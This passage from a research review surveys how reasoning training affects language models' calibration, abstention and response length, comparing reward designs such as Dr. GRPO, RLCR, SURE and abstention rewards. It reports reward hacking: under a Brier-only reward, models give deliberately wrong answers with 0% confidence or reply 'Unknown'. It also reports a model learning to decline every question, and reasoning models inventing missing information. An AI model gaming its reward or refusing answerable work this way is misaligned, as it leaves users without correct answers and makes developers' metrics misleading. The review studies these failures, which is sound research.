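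Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It divides by a constant instead of the response's length, so a token has the same weight in a long response as in a short one. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues that a model learns most from questions it gets right about half the time. Liu and colleagues also found the length bias in all five open-source versions of PPO they checked. PPO is an older method whose formula doesn't call for dividing by length.

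They then trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with the standard and corrected versions of GRPO. With the standard version, responses kept getting longer even after the reward nearly stopped rising. The corrected version largely prevented this and made wrong responses much shorter on five mathematics benchmarks, without lowering accuracy.

Responses still grew along with the reward under the corrected version, so the bias explains only part of the growth. Working through more steps can also help a model solve a problem, so rewarding right answers can favor longer chains. Reinforcement learning can also shorten chains. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which already wrote very long chains, with standard GRPO. The model's average response on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 9,250 tokens to 5,998,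 while accuracy rose from 68.9% to 70.6%.

### Conflicting results on confidence

Experiments on longer reasoning and overconfidence have reached opposite conclusions. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that it made a model more overconfident, and Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found the same on some questions. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found better calibration, as did Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*. With newer models, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found no consistent effect. The experiments differ in nearly every respect:

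| Study | Models | Task | What varied | Measure of confidence | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Predict experts' confidence in scientific statements | Token budget, from 0 to 24,576 | Predicted labels against the experts' labels | More overconfident |
| Mei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini | Five sets of factual, reasoning and exam questions | Three levels of effort | Stated percentage | Better calibrated where accuracy rose, worse where it stalled |
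| Yoon and colleagues | Six reasoning models, about 32 billion parameters each | Factual and exam questions | Reasoning model or ordinary counterpart | One of ten stated ranges | Better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons |
| Guan and colleagues | Three pairs, from Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI | List every solution to a problem | Long or short chains | Stated percentage against the share of solutions found | Less overconfident |
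| Hobor and colleagues | Nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Estimate population statistics | Three levels of effort | 95% intervals | No consistent effect |

Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict the confidence label (low, medium, high or very high) that report authors had given each of 300 statements in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. Its predictions were 6% too confident on average without reasoning and 21.3% too confident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about what causes cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

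This measure shows whether the model overestimates the experts' confidence, not whether it overestimates its own chance of being right, so it isn't calibration in the usual sense. A model could wrongly predict "very high" while giving that prediction only a 40% chance of being correct. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget.

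Mei and colleagues measured models' confidence in their own answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8 points and reduced calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts that a model either knows or doesn't, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more. Averaged over all five question sets, more reasoning improved calibration, although the paper's summary emphasizes the growing overconfidence.

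That emphasis comes partly from a separate analysis of questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. That confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet between low and high effort.

Greater confidence in wrong answers is undesirable, but it doesn't by itself show that calibration got worse. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence, right or wrong, and more reasoning raises both its accuracy and that confidence from 60% to 80%. The model is perfectly calibrated before and after, yet its confidence in the remaining wrong answers has risen by 20 points. The SimpleQA result is stronger evidence of overconfidence, because accuracy there hardly improved.

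Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base. On TriviaQA, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 32B got 71.8% of questions right with an ECE of 0.129. A reasoning version trained on DeepSeek R1's output got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.042. On another factual test, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart but still better calibrated, so higher accuracy can't explain the whole improvement in calibration.

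The exact count of 33 out of 36 is a little doubtful because the published tables give identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on all six sets of questions, which looks like a copying error. The other four reasoning models show the same overall pattern. Even these models seldom stated a confidence below 55%.

Guan and colleagues gave models problems with many solutions, such as finding every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. With the numbers 1 to 5 and a target of 6, the solutions are 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 1 + 2 + 3. If a model lists only 1 + 5 and reports 95% confidence that its list is complete, it is overconfident by about 62 points, because it has found only a third of the solutions.

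On a timetabling version of the task, ECE was above 0.78 for all three models that wrote short chains. Among the models that wrote long chains, OpenAI's o4-mini had an ECE below 0.10, but the two openly available models stayed above 0.56. Longer chains were also associated with lower stated confidence. Part of the improvement came from finding more solutions, and the models in the DeepSeek and OpenAI pairs were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chain length.

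Hobor and colleagues asked models for figures such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness, each with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the level of reasoning effort. More effort made the ranges wider but didn't significantly increase how often they contained the true value. Model size mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison between effort levels is imperfect because models didn't always answer the same questions at each level. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of its smallest budget before it could answer on 89% of the questions.

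### What could reconcile the results

Changes in accuracy explain some of the disagreement. When extra reasoning helps an overconfident model solve more problems, its calibration improves even if its stated confidence never changes, because its accuracy moves closer to that confidence. If the reasoning raises the model's confidence but not its accuracy, calibration gets worse. This fits the results of Mei and colleagues on GPQA and SimpleQA, and those on the climate task, where overconfidence grew while accuracy fell.

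*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for why a chain of reasoning can raise confidence without raising accuracy. It assumes that the model picks an answer at the start and never changes it, and that stated confidence rises with the amount of supporting text. If the chain in the bridge example opens with 14 March 1871, every later sentence makes that date look better supported, but its chance of being right stays at 35%. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so its practical relevance depends on how often models keep their first answer in real chains.

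In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, considering other answers improved a reasoning model's calibration more than commenting on confidence did. They took chains of thought written by the Qwen2.5 reasoning model, used GPT-4.1 to delete the parts that explored alternatives or backtracked, and asked the model to answer again from what was left. Its accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no chain at all. Removing only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised the ECE to 0.109, and removing only the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised it to 0.063.

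They also stopped chains of reasoning partway through and asked the model for an answer and how confident it was. In reasoning models, calibration generally improved as the chain went on. In ordinary models asked to reason step by step, it showed no consistent improvement and sometimes got worse. Adding the word "Wait" to make reasoning models continue past the point where they would have stopped didn't reliably help. Longer chains helped when the model used them to examine alternatives, but extra length alone added little.

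Guan and colleagues similarly argue that models become overconfident by settling too early on a few lines of reasoning, which they call cognitive rigidity. When they added the sentence "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a short-chain model's answer, the model found more solutions and became slightly less overconfident. Combining the solutions from 32 separate long chains raised the share of solutions that Qwen3-8B found on the timetabling task from 10% to 50%, and lowered its ECE from 0.77 to 0.64. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, attention (the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens) was spread more widely during long chains, but this doesn't show that narrow attention causes overconfidence.

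Checking a model's reasoning for mistakes can also improve calibration. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws, then state a new confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

The result can also depend on how confidence is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning worsened the calibration of their token probabilities in most settings, in one case raising ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. But when confidence was measured by agreement between repeated samples, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 comparisons. This is probably because once a model has stated a conclusion in its reasoning, it gives that answer a very high probability whether or not the answer is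 right. Repeated samples contain separate chains of reasoning that can reach different conclusions, so comparing them can reveal uncertainty that the token probabilities don't show.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Better calibrated percentages don't guarantee that a model will decline a question it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. Other questions contain false premises, have no known answer or depend on events after the model's training. The benchmark also counts an answer that clearly expresses uncertainty as an abstention.

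The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it is meant to help. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it got more of the answerable questions right but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often. The other reasoning model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

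Both models learned to reason by imitating reasoning chains that other models wrote, so the 24% drop isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during instruction tuning and DPO, then fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, as one would expect if training gives a wrong guess and an abstention the same reward of zero. The judge that identified abstentions, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

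The reasoning models' chains often contained doubts that didn't reach the final answer. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it saw the chain as well as the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models could recognize an unsolvable problem even when they answered it.

Differences in testing may explain why Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning training helped while Kirichenko and colleagues found that it hurt. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence rating, which gave the model a place to report doubts from its chain. AbstentionBench, the benchmark Kirichenko and colleagues used, didn't ask for one, so the model had to mention any doubts unprompted. Yoon and colleagues also used answerable questions, which tested whether the model could answer them, whereas the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench tested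 whether it could detect a problem with the question.

### Shorter chains and better abstention

If a model has already noted in its reasoning that information is missing, stopping there might prevent it from inventing that information. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, analyzed responses from 83 people who decided whether mathematics and common-sense questions were answerable, then typed an answer or explained what was missing. People took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones and usually classified both correctly. Reasoning models abstained less reliably, and their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Yet they typically first mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

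The researchers designed a reward, called SURE, that discourages reasoning past that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the chain, and k is the position of the first sentence stating that information is missing. If there is no such sentence, the last term is zero. Suppose a problem can't be solved, the chain first states that information is missing in sentence 10, and the model correctly abstains. The reward is 0.63 if the chain runs to 40 sentences and 0.92 if it stops after 12.

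They trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with this reward. According to the paper's summary, chains became 44% shorter on average and abstention improved by 14.7%, though the results section puts the improvement in abstention at 17.5 percentage points. They also trained the same models with a reward for accuracy alone, and with one that combined accuracy with an ordinary length penalty. In the table, chain lengths are averages for all four models, while the last two columns cover only the 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and false premises.

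| Reward | Tokens per chain, unanswerable | Tokens per chain, answerable | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,261 | 1,055 | 69% | 72% |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | 77% | 72% |
| Accuracy alone | 1,170 | 1,068 | 85% | 69% |
| Accuracy with length penalty | 243 | 275 | 84% | 64% |

The reward for accuracy alone improved abstention more than SURE did, although it shortened chains by only 7% on unanswerable questions and slightly lengthened them on answerable ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that shorter chains cause better abstention. A more likely cause is that all three rewards gave credit for appropriate abstentions. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the models had many chances to earn that credit.

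SURE still has a practical advantage, because in this test it roughly halved the length of the reasoning chains without lowering accuracy on answerable questions. Accuracy on those questions fell under the other two rewards, so some of the extra abstention they produced may have been excessive caution. On subjective and false-premise questions, rewarding accuracy alone again raised abstention more than SURE did, from 46% to 73% compared with 61% under SURE, but it lowered accuracy on answerable questions. All the models were small, and their prompt warned them that information might be missing, so gains or losses could be larger in ordinary use.

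### When length penalties cost accuracy

Developers often shorten reasoning chains by adding a length penalty to the training reward. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that early in this training, shorter responses to a given question were more likely to be right than longer ones, so the model could safely cut text. As responses got shorter, this advantage shrank toward zero and accuracy fell. A stronger penalty made both happen faster. The researchers conclude that the penalty at first removes redundant steps and later starts to remove useful ones.

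They proposed a different method, which gives extra weight to the shortest right response in each group. A short wrong response gets no such bonus, so the model can't gain just by writing less. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8,809 | 68.4% |
| GRPO alone | 5,689 | 69.5% |
| Extra weight on the shortest right response | 4,716 | 71.3% |
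| Penalty based on a fixed length | 4,712 | 66.3% |
| Penalty based on the group's lengths | 2,993 | 60.3% |

The new method and the fixed-length penalty produced responses of nearly the same length, but their accuracy differed by five points. The way a developer shortens the chains can therefore matter as much as their final length. Cutting chains off at a token limit also lowers accuracy on hard mathematics problems, where the researchers found that accuracy kept rising as they allowed longer responses.

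They measured accuracy and length but not confidence, so it is unclear how either method affects calibration. Judging by Yoon and colleagues' deletion experiment, a length penalty that removed alternatives and backtracking from a model's reasoning could make the model much more overconfident without changing its accuracy.

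## Training a model to state its confidence or decline to answer

The basic reward for checkable answers depends on whether the model is right, regardless of how confident it claimed to be. A developer can change the reward so that a model scores higher when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right, or so that "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer. Cheaper methods leave the training unchanged and use a prompt, an outside check or a measurement of the model's activations. All of these can reduce overconfidence, but some make responses longer and some lead the model to give fewer correct answers.

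### Why rewarding calibration alone fails

The Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, seems a natural basis for a reward. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. With the score made negative, so that higher is better, the model gets −(1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. On average, it gets

expected reward = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

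The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so for any given answer the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The flaw is in the remaining term, −p(1 − p), which depends on the answer the model chooses. It is zero both for an answer that is sure to be right and for one that is sure to be wrong. In the bridge example, the best guess has a 35% chance of being right, so giving it with 35% confidence scores −0.23 on average. Replying "31 February" with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model gets a higher reward for an answer that is certain to be wrong than for its best guess.

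Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do learn to do this. They trained three small models with 13 rewards, using two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several supplied paragraphs. When rewarded only for correctness, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 solved 67% of the problems in BigMath, one of the mathematics sets, with an ECE of 0.32. When rewarded only on the Brier score, it solved about 0.01%, with an ECE of 0.005. Accuracy fell almost to zero on the other three sets too.

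The ECE of 0.005 means very little, even though it is very low. The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted a 0 to about 0.5%. A model that is always wrong and always states 0 therefore has an ECE of 0.005. Tan and colleagues call this behavior confidence reward hacking. In some cases the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of attempting an answer.

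### Adding a reward for correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, repaired the reward by adding one point for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The extra point is worth p on average, so the expected total becomes

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

Honest confidence is still the best policy, and it now earns p². This rises with p, so the model always gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table compares the two rewards when the model states its confidence honestly:

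| Chance of being right | Calibration alone | Calibration plus correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 35% | −0.23 | 0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. After working out its answer, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence score. The researchers trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense.

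| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR matched the accuracy of ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, to within a point and was far better calibrated. Its confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 (chance level) for ordinary training.

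The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where an ECE of 0.21 is still high. The model's confidence scores were also often inconsistent there. If it gives one date for the bridge in one run and a different date in another, its confidence in the two dates shouldn't add up to more than 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions.

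Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. The model trained with RLCR answered 72.7% of mathematics questions correctly with an ECE of 0.10, while the model trained with the correctness reward answered 72.9% correctly with an ECE of 0.26. A variant of RLCR first trained the model to imitate 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the ECE to 0.08, but it also lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

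The confidence scores can also make answers more accurate. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each vote by its stated confidence. The winning answer was right more often than with an ordinary majority vote, so the scores are useful even if the reader never sees them, although every extra sample costs money.

### How much text the uncertainty analysis adds

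RLCR's uncertainty analysis more than doubles the length of the output. To find out how much it contributes, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip it, and asked the ordinarily trained model to write one. These are the results on HotpotQA:

| Training | Writes an analysis | Average tokens | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 |
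| Correctness reward | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 |
| Correctness reward | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 |

Without the analysis, RLCR used only 21 more tokens than ordinary training and still had a much lower ECE, 0.09 instead of 0.37. Asking the ordinarily trained model for an analysis added 132 tokens but hardly improved its calibration. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward, which a developer could use without adding much text. On unfamiliar questions, the analysis helped about as much, lowering RLCR's ECE from 0.26 to 0.21 and adding 121 tokens.

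The extra tokens don't have to make the visible answer longer, because the analysis is a separate part of the output and a chatbot could show only the answer and the score. The token counts cover short factual questions, so we can't tell from them whether RLCR would change the length of an explanation or a biography. A single score for the whole of such a text would also give the reader little information.

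### Getting the balance right

The repair depends on how much weight the reward gives to calibration. If the Brier term counts double, an honest model expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below 50%. If the model's best answer has only a 35% chance of being right, the model again scores higher on average by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has a similar problem because its penalty for a confident error has no limit. With one point added for a correct answer, the model still scores higher on average by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

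Tan and colleagues tested the double weight on the modified HotpotQA questions. With both relevant paragraphs supplied, the Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy was 53%, compared with 63% under the correctness reward. With both removed, it was 10% instead of 21%. The model gave up mainly on the harder questions, as the formula predicts. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. The model initially solved only 16% of these problems, so at first most attempts probably earned less reward than giving up would have. On BigMath, doubling the weight did almost no harm.

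A reward that passes the mathematical test can still produce a less accurate model. Tan and colleagues also tried one that in theory always favors a serious attempt but punishes confident errors very heavily. Qwen 2.5 trained with it reached 26% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 42% for the correctness reward and 41% for the equal-weight version used in RLCR.

A low ECE can also hide errors that depend on difficulty. With the equal-weight reward, Qwen 2.5 had an ECE of 0.02 on BigMath as a whole, but its average confidence was 9 points below its accuracy on the easiest third of problems and 19 points above it on the hardest third. The model had learned how often it was right at each level of confidence, but it couldn't fully tell hard problems from easy ones.

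### What the reward does to refusals

None of these rewards gives points for abstaining, but they still change how often a model abstains. Tan and colleagues used an AI judge to identify replies in which Qwen 3 4B declined to answer. The table compares HotpotQA questions that still had both relevant paragraphs with those that had neither. An abstention counts as incorrect in the accuracy figures.

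| Reward | Declined, with paragraphs | Correct, with paragraphs | Declined, without | Correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.8% | 53.9% | 26.6% | 11.4% |
| Correctness | 0.2% | 66.6% | 6.0% | 21.3% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.8% | 66.4% | 25.1% | 18.9% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 3.3% | 64.9% | 52.6% | 13.8% |
| Brier alone | 92.8% | 2.5% | 95.5% | 0.1% |

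Training with the correctness reward alone nearly eliminated abstention, even on questions whose evidence was missing. Adding the Brier term kept abstention close to its original level, probably because the model then gains little by replacing "I don't know" with a weak guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right receives an average of 0.10 under the correctness reward but only 0.01 under the combined reward.

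On the questions without evidence, the combined reward produced about 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred than the correctness reward, and only about 2 fewer correct ones. It caused almost no extra refusals when the paragraphs were present. A second AI judge counted more abstentions overall but ranked the rewards in the same order.

The double-weight reward may suit a developer who wants a cautious model, though it fails if the aim is maximum accuracy. For every hundred questions without evidence, it led to about 39 fewer wrong answers and about 7 fewer correct ones than the correctness reward. The model also declined to answer 3.3% of the questions for which it had the necessary paragraphs. Tan and colleagues point out that declining may be more responsible than speculating in some applications, and show how to build a reward that favors abstention below a chosen level of confidence. The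 collapse on DeepMath shows the risk of rewarding abstention in a model that still gets most of its answers wrong.

### Rewards for right, wrong and "I don't know"

A simpler reward dispenses with the confidence score. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave a model one point for a right answer, took one away for a wrong one, and gave a reward r for "I don't know". Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it pays only when p is above (1 + r) / 2. They trained two models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option:

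| Model | Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | Before training | | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | Before training | | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
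| Granite 3.3 2B | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At −0.5, neither model ever abstained. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so abstaining offers no advantage at that setting.

At 0.3, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred than before training, but also 17 fewer correct ones. Of the answers it gave, 82% were right, up from 71%. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the gains and losses cancel out. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the trained model is clearly better.

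The Qwen results offer little support for Jha and colleagues' conclusion that moderate abstention rewards reduce errors without severely lowering accuracy. With an abstention reward of 0, the model lost about ten correct answers per hundred and avoided almost no wrong ones. With a reward of −0.25, it did worse on both counts. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so chance could shift any of these percentages by up to ten points.

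Granite's results show what can happen when a model is poor at distinguishing the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. Granite was right a little under half the time. If a model with that accuracy assigns every question the same confidence, its best policy is to abstain on all of them once the threshold reaches 65%. Granite learned to do this, which avoids all errors but makes the model useless.

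On open-ended mathematics questions, Granite had the opposite problem. Before training, it chose "I don't know" on just 0.03% of them, even though the prompt offered the option. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model produces, and with eight attempts per question, the model would abstain at least once on only about one question in 400. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained, though its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

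The researchers therefore added an earlier stage to teach the model to abstain, using examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. Per hundred questions, it gave 28 fewer wrong answers and 11 fewer correct ones than the original model. Compared with the model that had only reinforcement learning, it gave just 8 fewer wrong answers and 31 fewer correct ones. Using "I don't know" only for questions the model had got wrong worked worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues think this is because the model answered "I don't know" about 60% of the time after the first stage and never recovered.

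Every question in these tests had an answer, so whenever the model abstained, it declined an answerable question, though often one it would have got wrong. The study measured accuracy and abstention but not response length. "I don't know" is shorter than most answers, but the model may still write a long chain of reasoning before saying it.

### Refusing without further training

Telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence requires no training. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared such an instruction with an external gate, a program that checks an answer before the user sees it. The gate sends the model the same question three times and once more in different words, then measures how well the answers agree and how many of their words appear in the supplied text. If the combined score is too low, the gate blocks the answer.

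Hintsanen tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 50 questions, ten of which the models could answer from the supplied text. The instruction cut GPT-4o mini's unsupported answers from 38% to zero, but the model also refused to answer one of the ten answerable questions. The gate blocked none of those ten, but it let through unsupported answers to seven of the ten questions whose sources contradicted each other. The model had picked one source and repeated its claim, so its answers agreed with each other, which the gate treated as good evidence.

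Using both removed the unsupported answers but kept the unnecessary refusal. One refusal out of ten is far too little data to estimate a rate, and all three models are old. The gate doesn't lengthen the answer the user reads, but it requires generating several answers for every question.

### Matching the wording to the confidence

A percentage or a refusal isn't always what a reader needs. In ordinary prose, a model can mark the one doubtful claim with a word such as "possibly" and state the rest plainly. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured how well models do this. Their method splits an answer into separate claims and has an AI judge rate how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. It compares that rating with the model's internal confidence, estimated from how many of 20 further answers support the claim:

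faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If the model states the bridge's date without a hedge and repeats it in 35% of samples, the faithfulness of that claim is 1 − |1 − 0.35| = 0.35. If it writes "possibly 14 March 1871" and the judge rates that wording at 0.4, faithfulness rises to 0.95. The measure ignores whether the claim is true, so a model that always states that Sydney is the capital of Australia is perfectly faithful.

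The researchers gave every level of internal confidence equal weight in the average score, so a model that always sounds certain would score about 0.5. Without special instructions, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten sets of questions. These included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking them to express uncertainty helped a little, and the exact wording made little difference.

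MetaFaith is a set of prompts that describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. Compared with a simple request, these prompts raised faithfulness on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.57 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini, from 0.53 to about 0.73 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.51 to about 0.64 for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues credit the description of self-awareness, but prompts that kept the examples of hedges but dropped the description produced at least half of the improvement in every model they compared, reaching about 0.69 for GPT-4o mini.

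Accuracy stayed about the same, and people preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. This suggests that people like hedges better when they appear in the right places. It doesn't contradict the evidence that people tend to rate hedged answers lower than plain ones, because both prompts asked for expressions of doubt.

In the tests without MetaFaith, the models declined to answer at most 5% of questions, so asking for hedges did not cause widespread refusals. The main results don't include answer length, and a limit of 250 tokens would have hidden any large increase. A model could satisfy the prompt with a single well-placed "possibly" or by adding a sentence of general caution to every answer.

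Hedges help only if readers interpret them as intended. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 human ratings of hedged sentences and trained a small program to give a sentence a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. These results may overstate the program's accuracy, because the researchers discarded about three-quarters of the ratings, mostly for being far from the average for their level of confidence. The remaining ratings therefore agree more closely than ordinary readers would.

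They then used the program to measure how much telling a model to hedge when unsure improves its calibration. On the obscure questions of SimpleQA, the instruction lowered GPT-5 mini's ECE from 0.48 to 0.34 and Qwen3 235B's from 0.30 to 0.19, but gpt-oss-120b's only from 0.66 to 0.63. Neither hedges nor numbers were consistently better. When GPT-5 mini stated a number instead of hedging, its ECE was lower on SimpleQA (0.29 compared with 0.34) but higher on NQ-Open, a set of easier factual questions (0.32 compared with 0.21).

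Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 8 billion parameters on examples of hedged answers. They report that its hedges became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones on several question sets. Fine-tuning removes the need for a special prompt, which few users would think to add.

### Reading and steering internal signals

A developer with access to a model's weights can estimate its confidence without asking the model to state it. Damani and colleagues tried two such methods on the model trained with the correctness reward. One was a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's final activations whether its answer is right. The other was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

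| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR's stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The probe was fairly well calibrated on familiar questions, but its AUROC was close to chance. It had mainly learned how often the model was right overall. The answer probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR did on HotpotQA, but it was much too high, because the model had usually chosen an answer in its reasoning before writing it down. A developer could scale the probabilities down, but the same correction might not work on other kinds of questions, where the probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

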